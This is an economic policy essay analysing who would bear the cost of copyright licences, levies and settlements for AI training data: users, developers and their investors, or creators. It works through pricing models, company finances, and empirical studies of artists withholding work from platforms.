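Peukert's second argument uses a simplified diagram of the market. He concludes that the costs fall more heavily on consumers because their net benefit from fresh data is larger than the developer's. But this comparison only shows who gains more from the data, and the group that gains more doesn't necessarily pay more.

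The 98% figure is therefore an assumption about prices that the calibration turns into dollars. Peukert's online tool lets readers change the parameters, but lowering κ in his formulas raises the starting price as well as reducing pass-through, so the formulas can't represent a market where AI is cheap and developers absorb most of a royalty.

### What computing costs restore

Real developers do pay for computing, which restores part of Peukert's conclusion. When κ is 1, his rule for how a royalty changes the price becomes p = p₀/(1 − r). A competitive developer would set exactly this price if p₀ only just covered the cost of serving a user. His formula therefore describes a market well when computing takes up nearly the whole price and developers have no profit to give up.

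How close AI is to that market has changed over time. Around the time Peukert finished his study, Anthropic's computing costs still exceeded its revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, they were less than half of revenue, which leaves much more room to absorb a royalty.

Suppose a $20 subscription costs $10 to serve, and four equal developers compete for customers with straight-line demand. A 1.5% royalty would raise the price by about 12 cents. Peukert's formula gives an increase of 30 cents, almost the entire royalty.

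If the royalty were half of sales, as in Peukert's calibration, the same four developers would raise the price from $20 to $28. At $20 they would make no profit, because they would pay $10 in royalties and spend the other $10 serving the user. His formula gives a price of nearly $40. A large royalty would cost users a lot in either model, but Peukert's overstates how much of it developers would pass on.

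Users would bear a larger share than in this example if developers already price close to cost or if demand is strongly curved. Peukert needs evidence of one or the other to support his case, and his calibration doesn't provide it.

### How large would the royalty need to be?

The size of the royalty in Peukert's calibration is even less certain than who pays it. It depends on the cost of keeping new work coming, which he puts at about $2.2 billion a year. In his appendix, Peukert measures the stock of works in the same units as A, which gives about 404 units. In each period, 1.5% of them go out of date. AI reduces the supply of replacements by 21.4%, and each missing unit costs $1.64 to produce. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 2.1, which he treats as billions of dollars.

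The $1.64 is an inflation-adjusted estimate of the fixed cost of producing a song. Nothing connects the 404 units to an actual number of songs, articles or photographs. The 1.5% is a monthly rate, while the model's surplus and revenue are annual. A yearly rate would have made the funding gap roughly eleven times as large, or more than $20 billion.

The AI market has also grown. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone nearly matched the $12 billion a year that Peukert used for OpenAI. On $50 billion of sales, a royalty of just under 5% would bring in the $2.43 billion in his calibration. Prices would rise by a much smaller percentage, whatever share of the royalty users bear.

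Peukert warns that his numerical results only illustrate how the model works and are "not policy advice." The same caution applies to his suggestion that regulators err slightly on the high side when setting the royalty, because too low a rate would leave AI with stale data. If users do pay 98% of the cost, they would also pay nearly all of the extra royalty.

### What businesses that use AI could lose

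Technology companies and their allies argue more broadly that users, especially businesses, would get AI later and that it would be less capable. These losses could be much larger than the royalty.

Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, estimate that restricting text and data mining would put €600 billion a year of economic value at risk in the EU. All three work for Implement Consulting Group. Google and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, commissioned the study. Businesses that use AI and their customers would bear most of the €175 billion loss from slower AI adoption and the €275 billion loss from weaker models. The rest is €90 billion in lost research gains and €60 billion from AI products that European companies would no longer develop.

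Thelle and colleagues reach the €175 billion by assuming that adoption would happen one year later. They start with a gain of €1.2 trillion in annual GDP after ten years of widespread adoption, then calculate how much lower it would be at that point with the delay. Much of this value would arrive late rather than disappear. They attribute the delay to legal uncertainty, and say that the debate over new rules may already have caused some of it. A clear licensing law could add to that uncertainty for a while and then reduce it.

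To estimate the effect of weaker models, Thelle and colleagues rely on an experiment by the Swiss project behind Apertus, an open language model. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on different sets of examples. When they removed examples whose licences were too restrictive, its score on a test of step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.513 to 0.253. Thelle and colleagues then assume that the hardest reasoning tasks AI could automate in Europe would drop from level 4 to level 3 on the difficulty scale of O*NET, a US database of occupations.

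That is a large extrapolation from one benchmark to a whole economy. The Swiss project found almost no loss on simpler tasks, as Thelle and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, a statutory licence wouldn't remove any works from the training data. The €275 billion figure might be relevant to a law that required permission, if many rightsholders refused, but it has little bearing on a levy or a blanket licence.

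The €60 billion figure draws on an earlier study by Peukert, which compared AI innovation in countries with different copyright laws. In their calculation, Thelle and colleagues cut Europe's potential income from producing AI by 30%. In his analysis for Parliament, Peukert estimates that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5% faster in countries with copyright exceptions. He adds that the effect of copyright law is difficult to separate from the effects of other differences between countries.

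The €600 billion figure includes no estimate of licence fees. The calculation has no royalty rate or pass-through rate, so it can't show how much of a fee businesses would pay. It also groups mandatory licensing with transparency rules and badly designed opt-outs, with no separate figure for licensing.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes a related argument but doesn't try to estimate the total. In comments to a UK government consultation, it argues that finding and negotiating with every rightsholder would be prohibitively expensive for developers. Even a cheap negotiation could cost more than the value a single work adds to a model. On this argument, developers would train on less material, and their customers would get less capable models. ICLE calls itself a nonprofit, nonpartisan research centre, but that description doesn't identify its funders.

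This is a strong argument against requiring a separate licence for each work. The money spent on lawyers and searches wouldn't go to creators, so users could lose without anyone else gaining. But most of these costs, like a lump-sum fee, would affect users through worse models or fewer developers before they raised prices. A statutory licence would avoid most of the negotiations. ICLE objects to collective licensing for different reasons, arguing that a voluntary scheme would leave out many independent creators and a mandatory one could give a single body monopoly power over the price.

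India's proposal has drawn a similar warning about access. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, compares a royalty on developers' worldwide revenue to a digital services tax and says that developers might limit what they offer in India. If a developer earned 2% of its revenue there, a royalty of 1% of worldwide revenue would take half of its Indian revenue. It might leave the market instead of doubling its prices. Indian businesses would then lose access, and the developer would pay no royalty.

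Some businesses that keep access would handle a price increase better than others, as Banerjee (2026) argues in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, written for CUTS International, an Indian consumer and policy group. A software company can raise its own prices if its rivals face the same increase, but a hospital with a fixed budget would have to use less AI or cut something else.

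## The case that AI companies and their investors pay

People who want AI developers to pay for training data usually describe the payment as a transfer from AI companies to creators. They argue that the companies used the works for free and now earn billions from the results, so a licence or levy would take back some of that money. If the payment has no other effects, it comes out of profits, and the cost falls on the founders, employees and funds that own shares in the companies.

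Music publishers have made the moral part of this argument forcefully. When Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026, they accused it of "one of the largest and most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026).

In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), the chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, a US group that represents copyright owners, adds that paying for works wouldn't hold AI back. The group's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists existing agreements as evidence of "robust and expanding" markets. These agreements show that developers can pay for some works and stay in business, but not whether shareholders or customers cover the cost.

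Anthropic has supplied one of the better arguments for a collective payment. In September 2026, while defending itself against music publishers, it told a US court that training a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all publicly available text, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). It was arguing that it had gathered song lyrics only as a by-product. But if a developer needs nearly everyone's work, nearly everyone has some claim to have contributed to its revenue.

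Separate licences could never pay all those people. Open Future argues that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the content that models train on, and that the deals that do happen are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. It therefore proposes a single fund.

Farchy and Blain (2025) give a fuller economic justification in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, written for the CSPLA, a council that advises France's culture ministry on copyright. They argue that AI differs from earlier unpaid uses of protected works because its output competes directly with the works it was trained on. If that competition leaves too little money for new human work, models will have to train on the output of other models and may deteriorate. Paying would therefore also benefit AI companies.

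Farchy and Blain would base the payment on what companies earn from deploying models. Training a model brings in no money until someone sells access to it or builds a product on it. They suggest basic rates for general models, higher rates for models that specialise in culture or media, and the highest rates for specialised models whose output competes with human work. Companies that build products on someone else's model would pay too.

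Mandatory transfers come up because direct negotiations are rare, but Farchy and Blain think such transfers adapt poorly to changes in the market. They prefer a voluntary marketplace and treat taxes on turnover as an idea to explore.

A government could use this reasoning to decide whom to charge, but the companies it charges won't necessarily bear the cost. Charging at two stages could also increase the total charge. If a software company buys $40 of model access to make a product that it sells for $100, a 1.5% charge on each sale comes to $2.10, or 2.1% of the final price, unless the law lets the software company deduct what the developer has already paid.

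### Why prices might stay the same

The economic case is simplest for models that already exist. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $500 million for the works in a model it released last year. This is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can change it. The developer's most profitable subscription price therefore stays the same, and shareholders bear the full $500 million.

Developers can bear most of a small revenue royalty if serving users is cheap. Suppose a $20 subscription costs $4 to serve, and four equal developers face straight-line demand. They would pass on 80% of a per-unit fee but only 16% of a royalty, because marginal cost is a fifth of the price. A 1.5% royalty would come to 30 cents per subscription, of which users would pay about 5 cents and developers about 25.

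A developer can earn a wide margin on each user and still lose money overall, because it also pays for training and salaries. This makes Anthropic's accounts hard to interpret. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss alone doesn't mean Anthropic would have to pass a royalty on to its users.

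The $5 billion of short-term computing is more informative. It equaled 29 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's revenue, before counting any long-term contracts, but it belongs in marginal cost only if Anthropic rented the chips to serve customers rather than to train models. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes, so additional sales usually require more computing. An additional AI sale therefore usually costs more to supply than another copy of ordinary software, which costs almost nothing.

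An AI company that can afford to pay a levy won't necessarily absorb it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, puts the money the company has on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic could survive a levy with that much money, but it will still raise its prices if that makes it more money.

### When developers sell below cost

A developer may charge a customer less than it costs to serve them because it expects to profit from them later. Its investors then fund the difference. Whether they would also fund a levy depends on how long they expect it to last.

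Suppose a subscriber costs $15 a month to serve, and four equal developers each expect that winning her now will bring $13 of profit later, so each treats her as if she cost only $2. With the same demand as in the earlier examples, where nobody subscribes at $40, competition pushes the price down to $9.60, and investors cover the remaining $5.40 of the cost.

A temporary 1.5% levy would come to about 14 cents per subscriber and raise the price by about 2 cents. Investors would cover the rest, since each subscriber would still be worth $13 to them later.

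A permanent levy works quite differently. If that later profit of $13 comes from $20 of later revenue, the levy will take 30 cents of it. Winning the subscriber is now worth only $12.70, so developers subsidise her less. Today's price rises by 27 cents, which is more than the 15 cents that the levy collects today. (If developers can also raise their later prices, today's increase would be smaller and some of the cost would reach users later.)

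Investors' willingness to lose money on users only weakly protects those users from licensing costs. Investors accept the losses because they expect future profits, and a permanent levy reduces those profits.

It's also unclear how much AI companies are selling below cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion overstates any subsidy to customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing financial instruments, which Mowshowitz attributes to the rising value of Anthropic's stock.

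Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, only about $10 billion more than it has on hand, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Paying customers as a group seem to cover most of its costs. Anthropic may still lose money on free users and on the heaviest subscribers, and other developers may subsidise their customers much more.

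### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers. It comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees. For most trade books, the author and publisher each get half by default, while claimants for educational books must state their own split. If claimants disagree about a book, they can submit evidence for the split they want, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

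A federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that copyright owners had claimed more than 91% of the shares, and that the judge awarded their lawyers $101 million of the $187.5 million requested. Some authors thought the settlement was too small, and others opted out and are suing separately.

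The settlement concerned piracy, though people often cite it as a price for training data. The court had objected only to Anthropic keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", whether or not it trained on them. The $3,000 a book reflects both sides' fear of a trial in which damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that buys its books lawfully may avoid that risk for the price of a copy, so the settlement is no reason to expect a training licence to cost as much.

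The settlement still fits well with the view that AI companies and their investors pay. It is a fixed sum for a library that Anthropic assembled years ago, so it gives the company no reason to charge more for its models. Anthropic pays in instalments, including $450 million on 19 August 2026 and another due by September 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The settlement is also small compared with investors' gains. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion, more than 30 times that amount.

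### Licence deals and open lawsuits

Voluntary licences cost far less than the settlement. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credits for OpenAI products. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Both agreements also let the AI company show the publisher's journalism to users, so only part of the money is for training.

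Those are among the largest news deals on record. Twenty contracts of News Corp's size would cost about $1 billion a year, less than 6% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

The lawsuits still in progress could cost more. Universal Music Publishing Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in January 2026 for more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is about $150,000 a song, the most that US law allows per work for wilful infringement. Sony and Warner Chappell brought a separate suit, and Kupferschmid counts over 100 copyright cases against AI companies in total.

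When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it warned investors that courts in the US and elsewhere have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Anthropic believes its training is fair use, but its shareholders bear the risk that judges disagree.

That risk gives investors a reason to want some kinds of levy. Mistral's plan includes protection from liability, and investors might accept a levy of 1.5% of European revenue to remove an unpredictable claim. But a European law wouldn't settle American lawsuits, and the largest claims against Anthropic are in American courts.

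### How much a 1.5% levy would take

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 15% of Anthropic's revenue comes from the EU. At its actual third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year worldwide and $10.2 billion in the EU. A 1.5% levy on the EU revenue would come to $153 million a year.

The next table compares several payments with the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. All amounts except the settlement are for half a year.

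| Payment | Amount | Compared with half-year computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement, paid once | $1.5 billion | 17% |
| One licence of News Corp's size | $25 million | 0.3% |
| 1.5% levy, if 15% of revenue is from the EU | $37 million | 0.4% |
| 1.5% levy on all worldwide revenue | $244 million | 2.7% |

Even the last of these, which no European proposal would require, is small compared with the cost of chips. Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing, according to Rijo.

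The same levy looks larger as a share of profit. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was about 8% of its revenue. A levy on 15% of that revenue would have taken less than 3% of the profit, but a levy on all of it would have taken 18%. At Peukert's royalty of about half of sales, Anthropic would have owed roughly six times its profit. Shareholders couldn't absorb a charge that large for long.

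### Which shareholders lose

Even when a levy comes entirely out of profits, it may cost later investors nothing. Suppose investors expect a developer to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and want a 10% return, so they value it at $100 billion. If a new levy cuts the expected profit to $9.5 billion a year, the value falls to $95 billion, and investors who buy at that price still expect a 10% return.

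Whoever owns the shares that day loses $5 billion. Someone who buys the company the next week pays $95 billion and earns $9.5 billion a year, the same 10% return as before. The levy continues every year, but the first owners have already borne the whole loss through the lower share price.

Anthropic's investors illustrate the same point. The company raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation just before it confidentially filed for its IPO. Every investor in that round could have known about the settlement and factored it into the price they paid. The cost fell mostly on those who already held shares when the market learned of the claim.

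In November Anthropic planned to raise about $61 billion from new shareholders, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. If buyers in such a sale expect a levy, they pay less for their shares and the earlier owners bear the cost. If a levy comes as a surprise after the sale, the new shareholders lose too, including any pension savers who own shares through a fund.

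### What happens to new investment

Existing shareholders can't take back the money they have already put into chips and training, but future investors can put theirs elsewhere. If they can get 10% from other companies, they won't accept 9.5% from an AI developer to help pay authors, so the developer has to match that return or do without their money.

A model that costs $10 billion to train might bring in $20 billion of revenue over the following year and cost $8 billion to serve. That leaves $12 billion, a 20% return on the training cost. If prices don't change, a 1.5% levy on all of the revenue takes $300 million and lowers the return to 17%. If the levy applies only to European revenue, and that is 15% of the total, the return falls to about 19.6%.

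An investor who needs 15% would fund the model in each case and bear the levy. One who needs 18% would fund it under the European levy but not under the worldwide one. The gap between what developers earn and what investors need is the amount that a government can take year after year without reducing development. If there is no gap, even a small levy stops some projects. Fewer or weaker models would then compete for users, and prices would rise until the remaining projects earned what investors need. Users would then bear the cost instead of investors, and part of it would fall on the chipmakers and cloud companies that lose orders.

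It is hard to tell whether developers have such a gap. The $965 billion valuation suggests that investors expect very large profits, but those who bought at that price may expect only an ordinary return. Early backers have done much better, but they also took a large risk. If governments claim a share only from the companies that succeed, backers of the next uncertain technology may demand a higher expected return before they invest.

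Uncertainty about the rate could discourage investment more than the rate itself. An investor who owns shares in many industries may be able to offset losses from a lawsuit against one company with gains elsewhere. A law that affects every AI developer is harder to diversify away, and she may want a higher return if she thinks a 1.5% rate could rise to 10%. A levy with a fixed rate and protection from lawsuits might lead her to accept a lower return.

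The money raised since the settlement is some evidence that payments of this size don't deter investors. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes problems at the company, yet Anthropic could still plan one of the largest share sales in history. But the settlement was a single payment for past conduct, so it is a poor test of how investors would respond to a charge on every future model.

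### Paying again for each model

Training licences are rarely a one-time expense. Farchy and Blain propose annual licences that the parties could renegotiate at each renewal, and a law could require a new payment for each new model. A developer could avoid that payment by not training a new model, but it can't escape a payment for a model it has already trained.

Suppose a new model would earn $3 billion more than the old one after the cost of serving users, and would cost $2.4 billion to train. A licence fee of $500 million leaves a profit of $100 million, so the developer goes ahead and its shareholders bear the fee. A fee of $700 million would mean a loss of $100 million, so the developer keeps selling the old model. Rightsholders then get no fee for the new model, and users miss an improvement they would have paid for.

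Annual renegotiation can also turn a fixed fee into something like a royalty. If rightsholders consider this year's revenue when they set next year's fee, the developer knows that each new customer will increase that fee, and it will take this into account when it sets its prices.

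## The case that creators lose sales when they are paid for data

A company that pays creators for their data may have less reason to help them sell their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a model of a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated content. In the model, creators lose customers but still end up with more money, because the data payments exceed the sales income they lose.

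### Two photographers and one platform

Suppose the platform sells pictures by two photographers, one better than the other, along with AI pictures from a model trained on both photographers' work. Shutterstock and Adobe Stock run businesses like this. Luo and colleagues give their illustrative values in abstract units, which are easier to follow when converted into dollars and 1,000 customers.

A picture by the stronger photographer is worth $70 to a customer whose taste it fits exactly, and one by the weaker photographer is worth $40. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line between the two styles. A customer will pay less the further a picture is from her taste, and the drop is $100 over the full length of the line. An AI picture is worth $55 to everyone, because its quality is the average of the two photographers' and each customer can ask for exactly what she wants.

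The platform sets one price for photographs and another for AI pictures. Each photographer gets 30% of the revenue from her own pictures. Staying on the platform costs the weaker photographer $516 and the stronger one $902, and either will leave if she can't cover her costs. When she leaves, the platform also loses her pictures as training data.

The table follows from their formulas. Incomes are after the photographers' costs.

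| | Before AI | AI without payment for data | AI with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none sold | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker photographer's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | none | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
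| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Consumer surplus | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

Without payment for data, the platform would much rather sell AI pictures than photographs, because it keeps all $55 from an AI sale but only $24.57 from a $35.10 photograph. Charging more for photographs would push more customers towards AI, but the weaker photographer would leave. At $37, she would have 30 customers and earn $333, which is less than her costs. The platform therefore charges $35.10 for photographs, the highest price at which her earnings cover her costs.

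Now suppose a law gives photographers 30% of AI revenue, split equally between those who let the platform train on their work. The weaker photographer receives $7,631 before costs, so she stays even if she never sells another picture. The platform no longer has to keep photographs cheap to stop her from leaving.

The platform now keeps 70% of every sale of a photograph or an AI picture. A customer who turns down a photograph will pay $55 for an AI picture, so the platform has no reason to sell photographs for less than that. Its most profitable price for a photograph is $62.50. Nobody would pay more than $40 for the weaker photographer's work, so she loses all her customers. The stronger photographer keeps only the 75 customers whose tastes are closest to her style.

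The AI is no better or cheaper than it was without the payment. Customers switch to it because photographs have become more expensive.

### Who pays in this model

The two photographers together gain about $12,500 from the law. Customers lose about $5,900 and the platform about $4,000. Total surplus, the sum of these gains and losses, rises by about $2,600 because more customers get pictures that suit them.

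Customers bear about 60% of the combined loss, even though the price of AI hasn't changed. A pass-through rate calculated from the AI price alone would be zero. Customers lose because photographs cost more and because those who switch to AI pay the full $55 that an AI picture is worth to them.

Users bear the cost differently in Peukert's model, where they pay a higher price for AI. Here the AI price can't rise, because nobody would pay more than $55. To measure what a licensing mandate costs users, researchers would also need to look at the prices of the creators' work that competes with AI.

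The platform's loss depends on how much it costs photographers to stay. If the weaker photographer needed more than about $845 to stay, the platform would choose to pay for data without any law, because sharing AI revenue would be cheaper than lowering the price of photographs to keep her through sales. A mandate would then change nothing. When her costs are only $516, the platform prefers not to pay for data, so a mandate reduces its profit.

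When AI is better, photographers gain more from the law, customers lose more, and the platform loses less. Suppose every customer values an AI picture at $70. If the platform doesn't have to pay for data, it raises the AI price to $70 but keeps the price of photographs the same, and both photographers keep their customers. If it must pay, customers buy only AI pictures, and the platform's loss from the law falls to about $2,900. Each photographer earns $10,500 before costs without selling any photographs, and consumer surplus falls to zero.

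A photographer might reasonably accept that trade, but in the model, income from sales and income from data are interchangeable. If she wants people to choose her pictures, or if her buyers later commission work from her, the data payment may not replace everything she loses when sales fall. Her income also comes to depend on the platform continuing to share its revenue.

### What gives the weaker photographer her power

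Without payment for data, the weaker photographer keeps her customers only because the platform needs her work. This follows from how Luo and colleagues set up their model. If she leaves, the AI can learn only from the remaining photographer, and it gets harder to use as a customer's taste moves away from that photographer's style. Customers then either all prefer the AI to the remaining photographer's pictures, and she leaves too, or all prefer her pictures, and the AI sells nothing. After losing one photographer, the platform can make at most $8,575, which is less than it made before AI.

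A real stock-image platform has thousands of contributors, so losing one would hardly affect it. The model is more realistic if the weaker photographer represents a group of photographers whose sales barely cover their costs. A price that makes one of them leave might make the rest leave too, and the platform could lose an entire kind of picture.

The argument also assumes that the platform loses a photographer's data when she leaves. Luo and colleagues say this assumption fits best when training licences need renewal or when the platform needs a continuing supply of new work. If the platform has permanent rights to everything she has uploaded, it loses only her future pictures when she leaves, so it has less reason to protect her sales.

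A statutory licence could have a similar effect. Under India's proposed blanket licence, for example, a photographer could leave the platform, but the platform might still be allowed to train on her old pictures. It would then have little reason to protect her sales, whether or not it paid her. In the model, by contrast, photographers who are paid can refuse to let the platform use their data.

The effect also depends on the size of the payment. The 30% in the example is far above the 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue that Mistral has suggested. Even if all 1,000 customers chose AI at $55 each, a 1.5% share split between the two photographers would give each $412.50. That wouldn't cover the weaker photographer's $516, so the platform would still need to leave her some sales. A levy paid into a national fund might not affect the platform's pricing if she could collect her share without staying on the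 platform.

Finally, one platform sets both prices and the photographers have nowhere else to sell. If they could sell through a rival or their own websites, a platform that charged $62.50 for photographs would lose some customers to cheaper sellers instead of moving them to its AI.

### Harder prompting and unequal contributions

Luo and colleagues also relax their basic model's assumption that a customer can get exactly the AI picture she wants with no effort. Real image generators often take several attempts, so the platform has to lower the AI price to compensate customers for the extra effort, which leaves less revenue to share with photographers.

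Moderate prompting effort doesn't change the main result. In the example, the weaker photographer regains customers only when the time and frustration of prompting are worth more than about $36 to each customer. At $55, the effort cancels the whole value of an AI picture and the platform earns nothing from AI. With other values, AI revenue could become too small to keep a photographer who has lost her customers before the platform found it worthwhile to sell her pictures again. Luo and colleagues don't work out what would happen then.

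They also consider a photographer whose pictures barely improve the AI's quality. If the photographers split the money equally, she still earns enough to stay. The platform needs her pictures because they make it easier for customers to get the styles they want.

If the photographers were instead paid according to how much their work improves the AI, the weaker one would receive $5,550 and the stronger one $9,713, not counting costs or sales income. Customers would pay the same prices and buy the same pictures as under an equal split, so the weaker photographer would still have no sales. The rule might not keep her on the platform if her work were much less useful for training. In the example, this happens when her pictures improve the AI about a tenth as much as the basic model assumes.

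### Developers that don't sell creators' work

OpenAI and Anthropic don't run bookshops or set the price of novels, so they can't make novels more expensive to push readers towards a chatbot. If a law makes them pay novelists, the mechanism that Luo and colleagues describe does not apply.

Paying creators for data could even increase their sales compared with free training. A per-unit fee or revenue royalty may raise the price of a chatbot a little, and a reader who finds it too expensive may buy a book instead. At a royalty of 1.5%, the effect would be small, and novelists would still lose about as many sales to AI as they would without the royalty.

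A creator can still lose sales if her licence also lets the developer show her work to users, as the News Corp and *New York Times* deals do. Someone who reads an article in a chatbot may have no reason to visit the newspaper's website. The publisher can ask for enough money to cover the lost visits, but a freelance journalist whose pay depends on web traffic might not get any of it.

Some companies, such as Amazon, have limited influence over both markets. Amazon sells books and develops AI models, but authors and publishers can sell elsewhere, and Amazon can't raise book prices as freely as the platform in the model raises photograph prices.

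### What creators do when companies train for free

Luo and colleagues let creators decide whether to stay or leave, but otherwise hold the supply of work fixed. They say it remains an open question whether payment would lead creators to produce more. Research on image platforms suggests that unpaid training makes some creators share less.

Peukert and his colleagues studied the effects of Unsplash's 2020 release of 25,000 pictures for AI research. Uploads fell by about 21%, but Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that, three years on, new pictures were only about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive than they would have been without the release. A model trained on the later pictures might therefore lose less than one would expect from the fall in uploads.

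The size of the fall is also uncertain. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) reports that an earlier version of the study put it at 40%.

Lin studied DeviantArt, a website where artists show and sell their work. In November 2022, the site launched an image generator called DreamUp and entered artists' work into AI training data by default. It reversed the default two days later, after protests. Lin compared digital artists with people who make jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work was less exposed to competition from an image generator. Among artists who didn't use AI, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works per month after the launch than they would have if they had followed the craftspeople's trend.

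The same digital artists didn't post less on Instagram, so Lin concludes that they were keeping work off DeviantArt rather than making less of it. The quality of what they still posted on DeviantArt stayed about the same, judging by how well it performed on Instagram. DeviantArt lost pictures it could have used for training, but the total amount of art produced may not have fallen. Esade likewise reports no significant change on Instagram among the Unsplash photographers.

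Artists who did use AI made up about 11% of Lin's sample, and those already on DeviantArt posted 55 to 60% more after the launch. A platform can therefore have more pictures in total but fewer made without AI, which may be the ones a developer most wants.

The fall was larger on LOFTER, another art platform. Lin cites research by Huang, Fu and Ghose, who found that artists posted 40 to 50% fewer works after LOFTER introduced an image generator and continued to post less after LOFTER removed it. A platform that upsets its artists may not win them back just by changing its policy, and offering money later might not work either.

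Other research suggests that artists care about how a platform handles AI. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a study in which creators became less active on a platform that launched an AI tool and more active on one that prohibited AI. Their main concerns were that AI would replace them, that AI work was low quality and that it infringed copyright. A training fee might settle the copyright complaint for some, but it wouldn't stop AI from competing with them.

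Competition seems to have mattered more on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* finds that illustrators uploaded less after a prominent image generator launched, while comic artists were less affected. A comic needs images in a consistent style from one panel to the next, which was harder to get from AI. Illustrators also received fewer bookmarks from viewers, which could hurt their businesses. Lin, by contrast, found no evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from other artists on DeviantArt.

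These studies support one part of the model by Luo and colleagues, that creators withhold work and platforms lose data as a result. But creators in the model leave only when they can't cover their costs. Some real artists left or posted less because they were angry about how a platform had treated them, and a lower price for photographs wouldn't have kept them.

Peukert's case for a statutory licence requires that payment would bring in new work. None of the studies can show whether it would, because none compares creators who received payment for training data with similar creators who didn't.

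Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, which inspired the payment scheme in the model, might provide better evidence. Researchers could compare contributors who received different amounts from the fund for similar pictures, and see whether higher payments led to more uploads. They would also need to check whether those uploads were newly made pictures or old ones moved from another platform.

### Paying only for proven losses

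Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes letting developers train on whatever they want and making them pay only when they cause serious harm ("Permission to Learn", an essay in the *Network Law Review*, 28 October 2026). According to Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026), creators couldn't stop a developer from training on their work. If their losses passed a certain threshold, they could recover the profits they would have made if the AI had never existed, minus the profits they actually made.

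Gans had described much the same idea earlier in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* In his account, small AI models use so little material that creators can identify the use and negotiate. He thinks negotiation won't work for large models, because each work adds very little and nobody can tell in advance whose business the model will harm. His plan in effect insures creators against losses, which should keep them investing in new work as if AI didn't exist.

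A payment for lost profits can be much smaller than a share of revenue. In the example of the two photographers, unpaid AI training reduced the weaker photographer's profit from $516 to zero, so she could claim $516. The stronger photographer couldn't claim anything, because she earned slightly more than before AI. Under the revenue-sharing law, each received $7,631.

Revenue sharing gives creators part of the value their work adds to AI, while Gans's plan would only compensate them for what they lose to AI. A photographer whose pictures greatly improve a model without reducing her sales would get nothing under his plan.

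His plan could also affect AI prices. If each new chatbot subscriber reduced novelists' profits by $1, and the developer had to repay them in full, the developer's marginal cost would rise by $1. It would pass some of that on to subscribers, as it would with a per-unit fee. It could also owe less by making its chatbot less of a substitute for novels. Creators would still bear any losses below the threshold.

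Brinsa thinks creators would also bear many larger losses. A novelist who has lost income would have to pay experts to show that AI was the cause before recovering any of it. If an expert charges $5,000 and she expects to recover $4,000, she won't bring the claim. A publisher with thousands of titles could spread that cost across all of them.

Gans's formal model avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone learns how much harm each creator has suffered once the AI is in use. He acknowledges that lost profits would be difficult to measure in practice and that smaller creators might struggle to collect. A threshold lowers the cost of running the system but rules out the small claims that are least worth pursuing. If valid claims often go unpaid, creators have less reason to keep working and developers have less reason to avoid harming them.

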